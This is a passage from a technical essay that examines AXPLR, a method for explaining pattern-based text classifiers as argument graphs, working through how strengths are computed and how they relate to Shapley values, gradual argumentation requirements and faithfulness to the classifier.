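Each pattern now has only one outgoing arrow, so the rule doesn't divide its strength. The default argument again ends at −0.3, but the strengths of the other arguments differ. In the top-down graph, "better" is the strongest argument against the default, at 0.75. In the bottom-up graph, it only weakens "nothing better", and the strongest argument at the top is "hot sausages". The choice of direction therefore affects what a reader sees first.

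### Why the rule divides

The simpler rule in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* passes a pattern's full strength along each of its arrows instead of dividing it between them. On the top-down graph, it would give "nothing" a strength of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and "better" a strength of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The default argument would then end at 0.1 + 1.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.6, or a 65% probability of "negative", whereas the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 57%. The rule gets the label wrong because it counts the 0.9 for "nothing better" twice, once through each arrow.

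The division makes AXPLR's rule slightly unusual. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* describes the usual method, which first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, then uses this number to adjust the base score. The first step uses only the strengths. In AXPLR, a supporter's effect also depends on how many other arguments it acts on, so two equally strong supporters can affect the same target differently.

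In the top-down graph, a pattern has the same number of outgoing arrows in every text, because its arrows lead to more general patterns and any text that matches the pattern must match those too. For example, "nothing better" always passes half its strength to "nothing" and half to "better".

In the bottom-up graph, the shares depend on the rest of the text. Suppose the classifier has also learned a weight of −0.7 for "pretty" followed by a positive word, and the review of the sausages also calls the fries "pretty good". The pattern "a positive word" still counts only once, because a feature is 1 or 0 however often its pattern occurs. But it now attacks two specific patterns and takes 0.6 off each, instead of taking 1.2 off "nothing better" alone. The strength of "nothing better" therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.7, even though the phrase itself hasn't changed. The classifier's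 sum has fallen by exactly 0.7, the size of the new weight, and the graph shows this fall correctly at the default argument. But the graph also attributes most of the change to "nothing better", which is harder to justify.

### Why the default argument always matches the classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that the agreement we saw at −0.3 holds for every text and for both graphs, whatever the weights. They sort the arguments by class and cancel matching terms. Giving every strength a sign makes the proof shorter.

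Let S(a) be the strength of an argument a if it supports "positive", and minus its strength if it supports "negative". If we sign base scores the same way, a pattern's signed base score is its weight w(a), and the default argument's is the constant.

Supporters have the same class as their target, so their signed strengths push the target's signed strength in the direction of their own sign. Attackers have the opposite class, and the rule subtracts their strengths. Once we include the signs, this subtraction also pushes the target in the direction of the attacker's sign. For example, in the bottom-up graph "better" attacks "nothing better", an argument for "negative". Taking 1.2 off a strength that counts towards "negative" has the same effect as adding +1.2 to its signed value. Both kinds of arrow therefore reduce to addition:

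S(a) = w(a) + Σ S(b) / ν(b)

The sum runs over every argument b with an arrow to a, whether the arrow is support or attack.

Every pattern has at least one outgoing arrow, because a pattern with no neighbour above it has an arrow to the default argument. Each pattern has a total S, which is its own weight plus whatever reached it from below. A pattern with ν outgoing arrows sends S/ν along each, so it passes on all of S. The arrows form no cycles, and only the default argument has no outgoing arrow, so all the weight ends up there. A weight may be split on the way, but its parts add up to the original weight and each arrives only once.

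The same reasoning takes two lines of algebra. If we add up the equation for all arguments, each pattern b appears ν(b) times on the right with a value of S(b)/ν(b), which makes S(b) in total:

Σ S(a) over all arguments = Σ w(a) over all arguments + Σ S(b) over all patterns

The left side contains the patterns and the default argument. Subtracting the patterns from both sides leaves

S(default) = sum of the matched patterns' weights + constant

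The signed strengths at the top level of the graph, plus a constant, add up to the number that the classifier puts into the sigmoid function. In the top-down graph, these strengths are −0.85 for "nothing", +0.75 for "better" and +0.5 for "hot sausages". With the constant of −0.1, they total +0.3. The bottom-up graph gives the same total, from −0.1 for "nothing better", +0.5 for "hot sausages" and −0.1 for the constant.

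Applying the sigmoid function to the default argument's ordinary strength gives the probability of the class that the default originally supports. Here that class is "negative", and its probability is sigmoid(−0.3) = 0.426. The remaining 0.574 is the classifier's probability of "positive". The conversion works because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z).

The proof works for any division into shares, equal or not, as long as they add up to the whole. For example, we could subtract the full 0.9 for "nothing better" from "better" and leave "nothing" unchanged. Their strengths would then be 0.3 and 0.4, and the default argument would still end at 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.3. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the equal split as an assumption, since the classifier gives each pattern a weight but not a strength. A correct total at the default argument rules out double counting, but it doesn't show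 that the strengths below it are right.

### Making the strengths positive

Negative strengths are correct but awkward to read. In the top-down graph, "nothing" is an argument for "negative" that supports the default argument, which represents a prediction that turned out to be "positive". Read literally, the graph shows a negative word supporting a positive prediction.

AXPLR therefore rewrites the graph before showing it to a reader. For each argument with a negative strength, it switches the supported class and reverses the sign of the base score. It then relabels each arrow, again as support if the arguments at its two ends now have the same class and as attack if they have different ones. The arrows keep their direction. AXPLR also removes any arrow that starts from an argument with a strength of exactly zero, though this hardly ever happens because learned weights have about 15 decimal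 places.

In the hot sausages sentence, only the default argument has a negative strength. It becomes an argument for "positive" with a base score of −0.1. The redrawn graphs have the following arrows:

| Graph | Arrow | Amount | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | "nothing better" → "nothing" | 0.45 | support | support |
| Top-down | "nothing better" → "better" | 0.45 | attack | attack |
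| Top-down | "nothing" → default | 0.85 | support | attack |
| Top-down | "better" → default | 0.75 | attack | support |
| Top-down | "hot sausages" → default | 0.5 | attack | support |
| Bottom-up | "nothing" → "nothing better" | 0.4 | support | support |
| Bottom-up | "better" → "nothing better" | 1.2 | attack | attack |
| Bottom-up | "nothing better" → default | 0.1 | support | attack |
| Bottom-up | "hot sausages" → default | 0.5 | attack | support |

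The default argument's strength is now −0.1 + 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.3 in the top-down graph and −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3 in the bottom-up graph. Both graphs now naturally show a "positive" prediction, which "hot sausages" supports and the negative patterns oppose.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove by induction along the arrows that rewriting the graph preserves the size of every strength and removes any minus sign. Rewriting changes how each argument is described but not its signed strength. For example, an argument for "negative" with a strength of −0.3 has the same signed strength, +0.3, as an argument for "positive" with a strength of 0.3.

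A pattern can also switch to supporting the other class. In the earlier example, "good" has a weight of 1.2 and "pretty good" has a weight of −0.7. In the bottom-up graph, "pretty good" starts as an argument for "negative" with a base score of 0.7. "Good" attacks it and lowers its strength to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The rewriting then turns "pretty good" into an argument for "positive" with a strength of 0.5, and "good" now supports it. The redrawn graph therefore shows the phrase as mild praise, despite its negative weight. Its base score becomes −0.7, which is negative because the pattern's own weight counts against the class it now supports. The original definition of base scores would not have allowed a negative value.

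A change of side in the middle of a chain affects the arrows on both sides of it. Suppose the classifier had learned to recognise the compliment in the hot sausages sentence, with a weight of +1.6 for the three-part pattern that matches "nothing better than". The top-down graph would then have these strengths:

| Argument | Class before | Strength before | Class after | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
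| "nothing better than" | positive | 1.6 | positive | 1.6 |
| "nothing better" | negative | 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 | positive | 0.7 |
| "nothing" | negative | 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 | negative | 0.05 |
| "better" | positive | 1.2 + 0.35 = 1.55 | positive | 1.55 |
| "hot sausages" | positive | 0.5 | positive | 0.5 |
| Default | negative | 0.1 + 0.05 − 1.55 − 0.5 = −1.9 | positive | 1.9 |

Before the rewriting, "nothing better" has a negative strength, so it weakens "nothing", which it supports, and strengthens "better", which it attacks. Afterwards it attacks "nothing" and supports "better", so the labels match the effects. The classifier's sum is now +1.9, which means an 87% probability of "positive".

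The relabelling affects a large part of some real graphs. All three classifiers have a default argument for the negative class (not spam, negative or genuine), which switches class whenever the prediction is "spam", "positive" or "fake". In the bottom-up graphs for clothing reviews, the average number of attacks falls from 8.1 to 4.1, while the average number of supports rises from 13.6 to 17.6. The default argument accounts for some of the lost attacks. But attacks also fall from 8.0 to 4.1 in reviews that the classifier correctly labels negative, where the default keeps its class. In those reviews, patterns must be switching class, as "pretty good" does once the weight of "good" has been counted.

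## What do the top-level arguments tell the reader?

A reader of an AXPLR explanation first sees the top-level arguments, which act directly on the default argument. In a simple bottom-up graph, these are phrases, and a phrase's strength is the combined weight of all the patterns inside it. In a simple top-down graph, they are mostly single words, and a word's strength is its own weight plus an equal share of the weight of every phrase that contains it. Many graphs are more complex, and an argument's strength can then be hard to interpret without the rest of the graph.

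### Shallow and deep explanations

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give lay readers a shallow explanation, which lists the default argument's strongest supporters with each one's pattern, the words it matches and its strength. It can also list the strongest attackers, as evidence against the prediction. They don't show lay readers the graph itself, because these readers may find it too complicated and may not be used to thinking in terms of attack and support. The list looks much like a flat explanation, but it ranks patterns by strength instead of weight and leaves out every pattern below the top level.

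Their example comes from the classifier that separates fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and it uses the bottom-up graph:

| Evidence for "fake" | Words matched | Evidence for "genuine" | Words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of "decidedly" | Definitely | "(" closely followed by "we" | ( we |
| "my" closely followed by "I" | My I | A type of "touch" | reception |
| "my" closely followed by a type of relative | My husband | A symbol | $ |
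| A type of "value" | cost | The word "bathroom" | bathroom |
| The word "like" | like | A type of "helpful" | helpful |

A reader learns more from the phrases than from their separate words. "My" could introduce a room or a bill, while "my husband" shows that the reviewer mentions a companion. "( we" shows that the reviewer makes an aside about a shared stay. A review that begins "My husband and I" would match both patterns that start with "my", since GrASP allows two extra words between the parts. The explanation drops those extra words, so one match reads "My I".

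However, seven of the ten entries are single words or symbols. A bottom-up graph puts a word at the top level whenever no more specific pattern matches the text, so the reader sees context only where GrASP has learned a suitable phrase. The entry for "reception" is also puzzling, probably because the program gave the word the wrong sense, as it did with "eating" in the restaurant complaint.

A deep explanation starts from the same kind of list but lets the reader open an argument to see which arguments support and attack it, and then open those too. In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's examples, the reader can open the pattern for "like" closely followed by "I" and find "like" and "I" underneath, both supporting it. With a top-down graph, the reader would open "like" or "I" and find the pattern underneath.

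### Three accounts of the same sentence

For "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the flat explanation and the two shallow ones give different reasons for the label "positive":

| Explanation | Evidence for "positive" | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | better (1.2), hot sausages (0.5) | nothing better (0.9), nothing (0.4) |
| Top-down | better (0.75), hot sausages (0.5) | nothing (0.85) |
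| Bottom-up | hot sausages (0.5) | nothing better (0.1) |

Only the bottom-up list puts "hot sausages" first. The top-down graph takes the phrase "nothing better" into account but still ranks "better" above "hot sausages", the ranking that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni objected to in the flat explanation. Half of the phrase's 0.9 goes to "nothing", where it strengthens an opposing argument without weakening "better".

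A more negative weight for the phrase would not help. If the phrase's weight is −x and the other weights stay the same, the classifier's sum is 1.2 − x, so it predicts "positive" only when x is below 1.2. The top-down strength of "better" is 1.2 − x/2, which is then more than 0.6. "Hot sausages" has a strength of only 0.5, so it can't come first in the top-down list while the prediction is "positive".

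### A phrase's strength as a total

The signed strengths from the proof, positive for one class and negative for the other, show what the bottom-up numbers mean. Suppose every general pattern has only one outgoing arrow, to the one phrase that contains it. The strength rule then passes each pattern's full signed strength to that phrase, so the phrase's final strength is its own weight plus the weights of all the patterns inside it. For "nothing better" this is −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.1.

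The same holds for longer chains. If the classifier had learned a weight of +1.6 for "nothing better than", adding the −0.1 from "nothing better" would bring it to 1.5. The phrase would then rank first for "positive", well above "hot sausages", and the explanation would match the reason a human reader would give.

This total is also the amount the phrase contributes to the classifier's sum. With the original four patterns, deleting both "nothing" and "better" raises the sum by 0.1, and deleting "hot sausages" lowers it by 0.5. These changes match the bottom-up strengths of −0.1 and +0.5.

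A phrase's total strength can hide conflicting evidence, though. A strength of 0.1 could belong to a phrase that the classifier hardly reacts to, but for "nothing better" it is the difference between 1.3 points of negative evidence and 1.2 points of positive evidence. A reader of the shallow explanation cannot tell these cases apart. In the deep explanation, the reader can open "nothing better" and see that "better" attacks it with a strength of 1.2.

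### A word's strength as a Shapley value

In the top-down graph, the phrases pass their weight to the words. If the classifier has a pattern for each word in a phrase, and the phrase's arrows lead straight to those patterns, each word receives an equal share of the phrase's weight. This is how "better" ends at 0.75 and "nothing" at −0.85.

These numbers are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who gain something by working together might divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in the group's earnings when they enter, a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

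To apply this to a text, we treat its words as the players. The earnings of a group of words are the sum that the classifier would compute if the text contained only those words, in their original order and spacing. With "nothing" and "better" there are two possible orders of entry:

| Order of entry | Credit for "nothing" | Credit for "better" |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing", then "better" | −0.4 | 1.2 − 0.9 = +0.3 |
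| "better", then "nothing" | −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.85 | +0.75 |

Whichever word enters second completes the phrase and is credited with the whole −0.9. Each word enters second half of the time, so its average credit is −0.45, the same share that the top-down graph gives it. The classifier has no separate patterns for "hot" and "sausages", so we can treat them as one player, which adds 0.5 whenever it enters and doesn't affect the credit of the others.

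The two possible credits for "better" are 1.2, its score in the flat explanation, and 0.3, the amount by which deleting it from the full sentence lowers the sum. Its top-down strength is halfway between them, at 0.75.

The same reasoning works for longer phrases. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains it using Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is the part of its value that remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups within it. In our example, "nothing" has a dividend of −0.4 and "better" has one of 1.2. The pair has a dividend of −0.9, the extra amount that appears only when both words are present. For a classifier that adds up patterns, a group's dividend is therefore the weight of the pattern that needs exactly those words. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. A top-down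 graph does the same when every phrase's weight reaches its words in equal shares.

The link to Shapley values follows from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's definitions. It gives the top-down strengths a clear meaning, but it also shows why they rank "better" first. Shapley values average over groups that leave out "nothing", where "better" is a positive sign, even though the actual sentence always contains "nothing".

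### What happens when patterns are the players

Researchers in argumentation also use Shapley values, but with arguments as the players. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) describes a method that measures how much one argument adds, on average, to another's strength when it joins some part of the graph. If we applied this method to AXPLR's patterns and redrew the graph for each group of them, the default argument's signed strength would always be the sum of the group's weights plus the constant. Each pattern would therefore add exactly its own weight, whatever order the patterns were added in, and its Shapley value would equal its score in the flat explanation.

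So the flat explanation also divides the prediction by Shapley's rule, but some of its groups of patterns could never occur. For example, one group contains "nothing followed by a positive word" but not "a positive word", and any text that matches the first pattern must also match the second. When the players are words, every group corresponds to a collection of words that a text could contain.

The result also depends on what it means to leave a word out. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that this choice matters more than the rule for dividing the total. They consider the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose last term depends on both features together. The original version of SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values, replaces a missing feature with what the known features suggest about it. If the features are correlated, each one's share contains extra terms that depend on the correlation.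 Another method, which accounts for the correlation differently, gives the first feature x₁ + x₁x₂/2. It splits the joint term in half, just as AXPLR splits the weight of "nothing better".

With text, the first approach could give "hot" some credit for the word "sausages" even when it doesn't appear, because the two words usually occur together. AXPLR's top-down strengths match the Shapley values only if leaving a word out means deleting it.

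### When the shares become unequal

The match can fail for phrases of three words. For example, a classifier might have patterns for the single words a, b and c, the two-word phrase ab, and the three-word phrase abc. The phrase abc has arrows to ab and c, but not to a or b, because ab lies in between. Half of abc's weight goes to c and half to ab, which passes on a quarter to each of a and b.

The Shapley value gives each word a third of the weight of the phrase abc. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the calculation for three players, which averages equally over the six orders in which they can enter. The last word to enter completes the phrase and gets its whole weight, and each word is last in two of the six orders.

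Whether AXPLR agrees depends on which shorter patterns match alongside abc:

| Other patterns | Share for a | Share for b | Share for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, c, ab | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a, b, c, ab, bc | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a, b, c, ab, ac, bc | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, ab | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |

The weights of the shorter patterns don't affect these shares. Suppose abc is the only pattern in the second row with a nonzero weight. The classifier then treats the three words alike, because it responds only when all of them are present. Yet c gets twice as much credit as a. This breaks one of the conditions that define the Shapley value, that players who contribute in the same way get the same payoff. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) calls this condition symmetry.

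In the hot sausages sentence, for example, suppose the classifier has learned "nothing better than" with a weight of +1.6 but has no pattern for "than" alone. The top-down graph then divides the 1.6 between "nothing" and "better", and the strength of "better" is 1.55. If the classifier also has a pattern for "than" with a weight of practically zero, the predictions stay the same, but half of the 1.6 goes to "than" and the strength of "better" falls to 1.15. The Shapley value of "better" is about 1.28 in both cases.

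Such cases are probably common, since GrASP may keep "nothing better" and "nothing better than" without ever forming a pattern for "better than".

Unequal shares can be reasonable. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any division of the dividends accounts for the whole prediction, as long as the shares of each dividend are not negative and add up to one. They doubt that the other conditions behind the Shapley value matter much for explaining models. In one of their examples, a model adds two features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. The ignored feature's Shapley value is ρ²/4 of the variation in the model's output, or 16% when ρ is 0.8. Its share is zero under a rule that divides the credit in proportion to the features' individual effects.

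That rule departs from equal shares to expose features that the model doesn't use. AXPLR's unequal shares serve no such purpose and depend on which shorter patterns GrASP happened to keep, so it is unwise to read much into small differences between top-down strengths.

### A word that belongs to several phrases

Bottom-up strengths have a similar problem. In the earlier review that also called the fries "pretty good", two phrases shared the 1.2 for a positive word, so the strength of "nothing better" no longer equaled the total for the patterns inside it.

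The split seems arbitrary, but it also follows Shapley's rule if we treat the phrases as the players. Whichever phrase enters first brings the positive word with it and gets the 1.2:

| Order of entry | Credit for "nothing better" | Credit for "pretty good" |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing better" first | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| "pretty good" first | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Average | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The averages are the bottom-up strengths. In this simple case, the same rule applies to words in the top-down graph and to phrases in the bottom-up graph.

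However, the reader sees only the averages. On its own, "pretty good" is mild praise with a score of +0.5. In this review it appears as weak evidence that the customer was unhappy, because half of the credit for the positive word goes to a phrase in another sentence. The shallow explanation doesn't show the reader how the credit was split.

Bottom-up graphs correct a phrase's weight by adding the weights of its parts, but this correction shrinks as more phrases share the same parts. If ten phrases in a long review contained a positive word, each would get 0.12 of the 1.2, and "pretty good" would end at −0.58, close to the misleading −0.7 that a flat explanation would show.

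### A word that occurs elsewhere in the text

AXPLR draws its arrows according to how the patterns are defined, without checking whether they match the same words. For example, "nothing followed by a positive word" is always more specific than "a positive word", so the graph links the two even if the text contains another positive word far from "nothing".

Suppose "delicious" and "friendly" are both on the list of positive words. With the weights from the hot sausages example, the classifier predicts "negative" for "There is nothing delicious in this dinner, but the staff are friendly", with a sum of −0.2, the same as without the remark about the staff. The bottom-up graph includes the compliment to the staff in the complaint about the food. Its only top-level argument is "nothing delicious", with a strength of 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1 for "negative".

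| Deleted words | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | |
| friendly | −0.2 | 0 |
| nothing delicious | +1.1 | +1.3 |

Without "nothing delicious", the classifier would have given the review a 75% probability of being positive. The phrase lowers the sum by 1.3, but the explanation gives it a strength of only 0.1. The explanation also leaves "friendly" out of the shallow list, although without the phrase, that word alone would sustain the positive evidence.

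A deep explanation might not clear this up. A reader who opens "nothing delicious" will find "a positive word" attacking it. AXPLR shows a part of the text that matches each pattern, which here could be either of the two words. If it shows "friendly", it presents praise for the staff as an objection to a remark about the food.

This happens partly because the classifier's sum doesn't record where a pattern matched or how often. But the positions are available in the text, and the explanation could use them. One remedy would be to add an arrow from "a positive word" straight to the default argument whenever such a word also occurs outside the phrase. The 1.2 would then split in two. "Nothing delicious" would have a strength of 0.7 for "negative", and "friendly" could appear separately with 0.6 for "positive". The default argument would keep its strength, since the shares still add up to the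 whole. These shares are also the Shapley values when the phrase and the word are treated as two players.

### How many arguments a reader needs

In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tests, the graphs average about 10 arguments for a text message, 16 for a clothing review and 19 for a hotel review, including the default argument. A correctly flagged spam message has about 36 arguments, joined by 49 arrows in the top-down graph and 61 in the bottom-up graph, which is too many for most people to follow. Spam that the filter misses has about 19 arguments, so it usually contains some signs of spam, but too few for the filter to flag it.

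Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wanted to know how long a shallow explanation should be, so they measured how many supporters are sufficient for a prediction. They start with the base score of the default argument, which stands for the predicted class in the rewritten graph. They then subtract the strengths of all its attackers and find the smallest number of supporters that brings the result above zero.

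The bottom-up graph for the hot sausages sentence starts at −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. Adding 0.5 for "hot sausages" gives 0.3, so one supporter is enough. The top-down graph starts at −0.1 − 0.85 = −0.95. "Better" raises this only to −0.2, so "hot sausages" is also needed.

For 80% of the test texts, the following numbers were sufficient:

| Texts | Supporters needed |
|---|---|
| Clothing reviews | about 1 to 3 |
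| Hotel reviews | about 3 to 4 |
| Messages flagged as spam | 4 to 6 |

Messages that the filter lets through often need no supporters, because the default argument already favours "not spam" with a base score of 5.8. Flagged messages need the most, because their supporters must outweigh both that score and any attackers.

The sausages example is unusual because its bottom-up graph needs fewer supporters than its top-down one. For text messages and clothing reviews, bottom-up graphs generally needed more, because they have more arguments at the top level and each provides less of the evidence. The additional context in a bottom-up explanation therefore tends to come with a longer list of supporters.

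Deep explanations need less space at each step. When a reader opens an argument below the default, one supporter is usually enough to explain the class it favours. If the argument has kept its original class, its base score is enough in most cases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that one or two supporters are enough at this level when space is short, but this limit doesn't cover attackers. In the sausages sentence, a reader who opens "nothing better" also needs to see its attacker, "better", to understand why the phrase counts for so little.

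## How faithful is the argument graph to the classifier?

AXPLR's graph takes its patterns, their weights and its final output from the classifier. The strengths of the arguments in between come from a rule that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose. Other rules would give these arguments different strengths and still lead to the same prediction.

### What comes from the classifier

The graph contains the constant and the weight of every matched pattern, so a reader could redo the classifier's whole calculation for that text from the graph alone. The default argument's strength always agrees with the classifier's sum.

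An explanation can reproduce the classifier's output without being faithful. For the hot sausages sentence, we could draw a graph with one invented argument, "the review mentions a restaurant", and give it a strength of 0.4 for "positive". Adding the constant of −0.1 would give the correct total of 0.3, but the classifier never used that reason. AXPLR avoids this problem because its base scores are the classifier's real weights. However, the classifier does not determine how those weights should be passed to the default argument.

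The classifier doesn't determine the arrows either. They follow from the definitions of the patterns, but those definitions don't specify which of two nested patterns should act on the other.

### Strengths that the classifier does not contain

The classifier never computes a strength of 0.75 for "better". That number depends on the top-down direction and the equal split. The strength of "nothing better" is 0.9 in the top-down graph and 0.1 in the bottom-up graph, for the same sentence and weights.

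Even if we settle on the top-down graph, we can divide the 0.9 for "nothing better" between the two words in any proportion:

| Share that goes to "better" | Strength of "better" | Strength of "nothing" | Strength of "hot sausages" | Classifier's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.50 | +0.3 |
| 50% (AXPLR) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | +0.3 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | +0.3 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.3 |

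"Better" is the main reason for the positive label when its share is below about 78%. Above that, the main reason is "hot sausages". The classifier provides no basis for choosing one row over another.

The survey by Čyras and colleagues distinguishes complete explanations, which map the whole model onto arguments, from approximate ones, which map only part of it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think AXPLR fits neither group and call it "complete but intentionally approximate". "Complete" is accurate, since every matched pattern has its argument, but "approximate" seems less apt. An approximation can be compared with a true value, and they say the arguments' strengths don't exist in the classifier, so there is no error to measure. It would be clearer to call the strengths a convention.

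We could test the strengths by comparing them with a true value that we supply. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest reading an argument below the default as a small prediction, so that in the bottom-up graph "nothing better" weakly favours "negative" with a strength of 0.1. If we give the classifier only the words "nothing better" and ignore the constant, the sum is −0.1, which matches. The same test fails for the top-down graph. The word "better" alone gets +1.2, and no text made from the words in these four patterns gets 0.75, which is an average over several texts.

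### Eleven requirements for a debate

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also check whether their graphs behave as people would expect of a debate, using requirements from Baroni, Rago and Toni's *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (2018), which sorts 29 properties from earlier research into 11 groups. Their follow-up paper, *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (2019), develops the analysis further.

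The table gives results for the raw graph, which can contain negative strengths, and for the redrawn graph, in which AXPLR has made every strength positive.

| | Requirement | Raw graph | Redrawn graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its base score | yes | yes |
| 2 | An argument with only attackers ends below its base score | no | yes |
| 3 | An argument with only supporters ends above its base score | no | yes |
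| 4 | An argument that ends below its base score has an attacker | no | yes |
| 5 | An argument that ends above its base score has a supporter | no | yes |
| 6 | Two arguments with the same base score, attackers and supporters are equally strong | yes | yes |
| 7 | Additional attackers make an argument weaker | no | yes |
| 8 | Additional supporters make an argument stronger | no | yes |
| 9 | A higher base score makes an argument stronger | yes | yes |
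| 10 | Weaker attackers leave an argument stronger | no | no |
| 11 | Stronger supporters make an argument stronger | no | no |

Requirements 6 to 11 compare two arguments that are alike in all other respects. Baroni and colleagues show that all eleven requirements follow from two principles. The first five follow from balance, the principle that an argument's strength should differ from its base score only if its supporters and attackers are unequal. The other six follow from monotonicity, the principle that an argument should not lose strength when the case for it improves or the case against it weakens.

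The raw graph satisfies only three requirements because of its negative strengths. In the earlier example with "nothing better than", the phrase "nothing better" weakened "nothing" despite supporting it, and strengthened "better" despite attacking it. The first effect breaks requirements 3 and 4, and the second breaks requirements 2 and 5. The redrawn graph removes all four violations.

### Why the last two requirements fail

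Redrawing doesn't help with requirements 10 and 11, because AXPLR divides an argument's strength by the number of arrows that leave it. Take the review "The soup was pretty good but the fish was not fresh", and suppose that the classifier has a pattern for the word "not" but none for "pretty". With made-up weights, the top-down graph is:

| Pattern | Weight | Outgoing arrows | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
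| "pretty good" | −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 for "negative" |
| "not fresh" | −0.8 | 2 | 0.8 for "negative" |
| "good" | +1.0 | 1 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for "positive" |
| "fresh" | +1.0 | 1 | 1.0 − 0.8/2 = 0.6 for "positive" |
| "not" | −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.8/2 = 0.7 for "negative" |

"Good" and "fresh" have the same base score and no supporters, and each has one attacker. The attacker of "good" is weaker (0.6 against 0.8), so under requirement 10 "good" should end up stronger than "fresh", but it ends up weaker because half the strength of "not fresh" goes to "not". A shallow explanation would therefore list "fresh" as the best evidence that the diner was happy, although the diner complained that the fish wasn't fresh.

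Requirement 11 fails in the same way. Suppose a review contains "really good" and "very fresh", with weights of +0.6 and +0.8, and the classifier has a pattern for "very" but none for "really". "Good" rises to 1.6, while "fresh" rises only to 1.4 even though it has the stronger supporter.

We could meet both requirements by sending an argument's full strength along every arrow, but this double counting gave the hot sausages sentence the wrong label. The same problem affects any rule that treats all arguments alike and considers only their base scores and the strengths of the arguments acting on them. To reproduce the classifier's sum when unrelated patterns match a text, such a rule has to add their full strengths to the constant. It must then also add a phrase's full strength to every word the phrase supports, so a phrase that supports two words counts twice. An exact rule therefore has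 to take the number of arrows into account or treat the default argument as a special case. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni kept the exact total and gave up two of the eleven requirements, which seems the right choice for an explanation of a classifier.

### What the requirements show

The redrawn graph meets nine requirements, so a reader can rely on its labels. If it shows one argument attacking another, the attack lowers the target's strength. But AXPLR relabels the arrows to make this true, so meeting most of the nine requirements only confirms that the relabelling works.

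None of the nine requirements involves the classifier, so if we replaced all its weights with random numbers and redrew the graph, the new graph would still meet them.

Balance and monotonicity also leave a lot of freedom in how to compute strengths. Baroni and colleagues list several rules that satisfy the strict forms of both but give different strengths. For an argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers with a strength of 1 each, one rule divides the base score by one plus the attackers' total strength, which gives 1/3. Another divides it by one plus the number of attackers plus their average strength, which gives 1/4.

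Requirement 6 limits AXPLR's split in some cases. If a phrase attacks two words with the same base score, and nothing else acts on them, the words must end up equally strong, so the phrase has to affect them equally. But in the hot sausages sentence, "nothing better" supports one word and attacks the other, so requirement 6 doesn't apply. The graph with 80% of the 0.9 going to "better" and the graph with the equal split both meet all eleven requirements, but they give different main reasons for the prediction.

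Prakken (2021) argues that researchers should say which kind of argument strength they are modelling before they evaluate a rule for it. He builds on Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric, which roughly concern whether the reasons support the conclusion, whether the argument survives objections, and whether it persuades people. AXPLR's base scores instead measure how much a pattern adds to a sum, so requirements for a good debate may not be the right test. Meeting those requirements may make a graph easier to read, but only testing it on people can show whether it convinces or helps anyone.

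### Is the graph only relabelled addition?

A sceptic could say that the graph contains no debate. Once we give each strength a sign, every arrow adds a share of one number to another, and "attack" only means that the two arguments favour different classes. Anyone with the flat list of weights and the definitions of the patterns could draw both graphs without using the classifier again, so the graphs add no information about the model. Their vocabulary may even mislead readers into thinking that the classifier considered "better", noticed "nothing" in front of it and changed its mind.

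This is correct for the patterns, since each matched pattern adds its weight regardless of the others. But the words interact. "Better" adds less to the sum after "nothing" than it would alone, because of the pattern that contains both words. The arrow connects that pattern to "better", while a flat list only includes it.

An explanation may also be useful even if it contains no new information. A reader will look at only a few patterns, so it matters which come first. By grouping related patterns, the bottom-up graph moves "hot sausages" ahead of "better". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni expect the grouping to help people who correct a model's mistakes by hand, because a pattern's weight can look wrong until they see the related patterns.

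This reply justifies grouping, but grouping doesn't require an argument graph. A program could add up the weights of "nothing better" and the patterns inside it, show the total of −0.1, and list the three weights underneath. That would give the same ranking as the bottom-up graph without mentioning attack or support. The top-down graph also groups related patterns but still ranks "better" first, so the reply doesn't cover every version of AXPLR.

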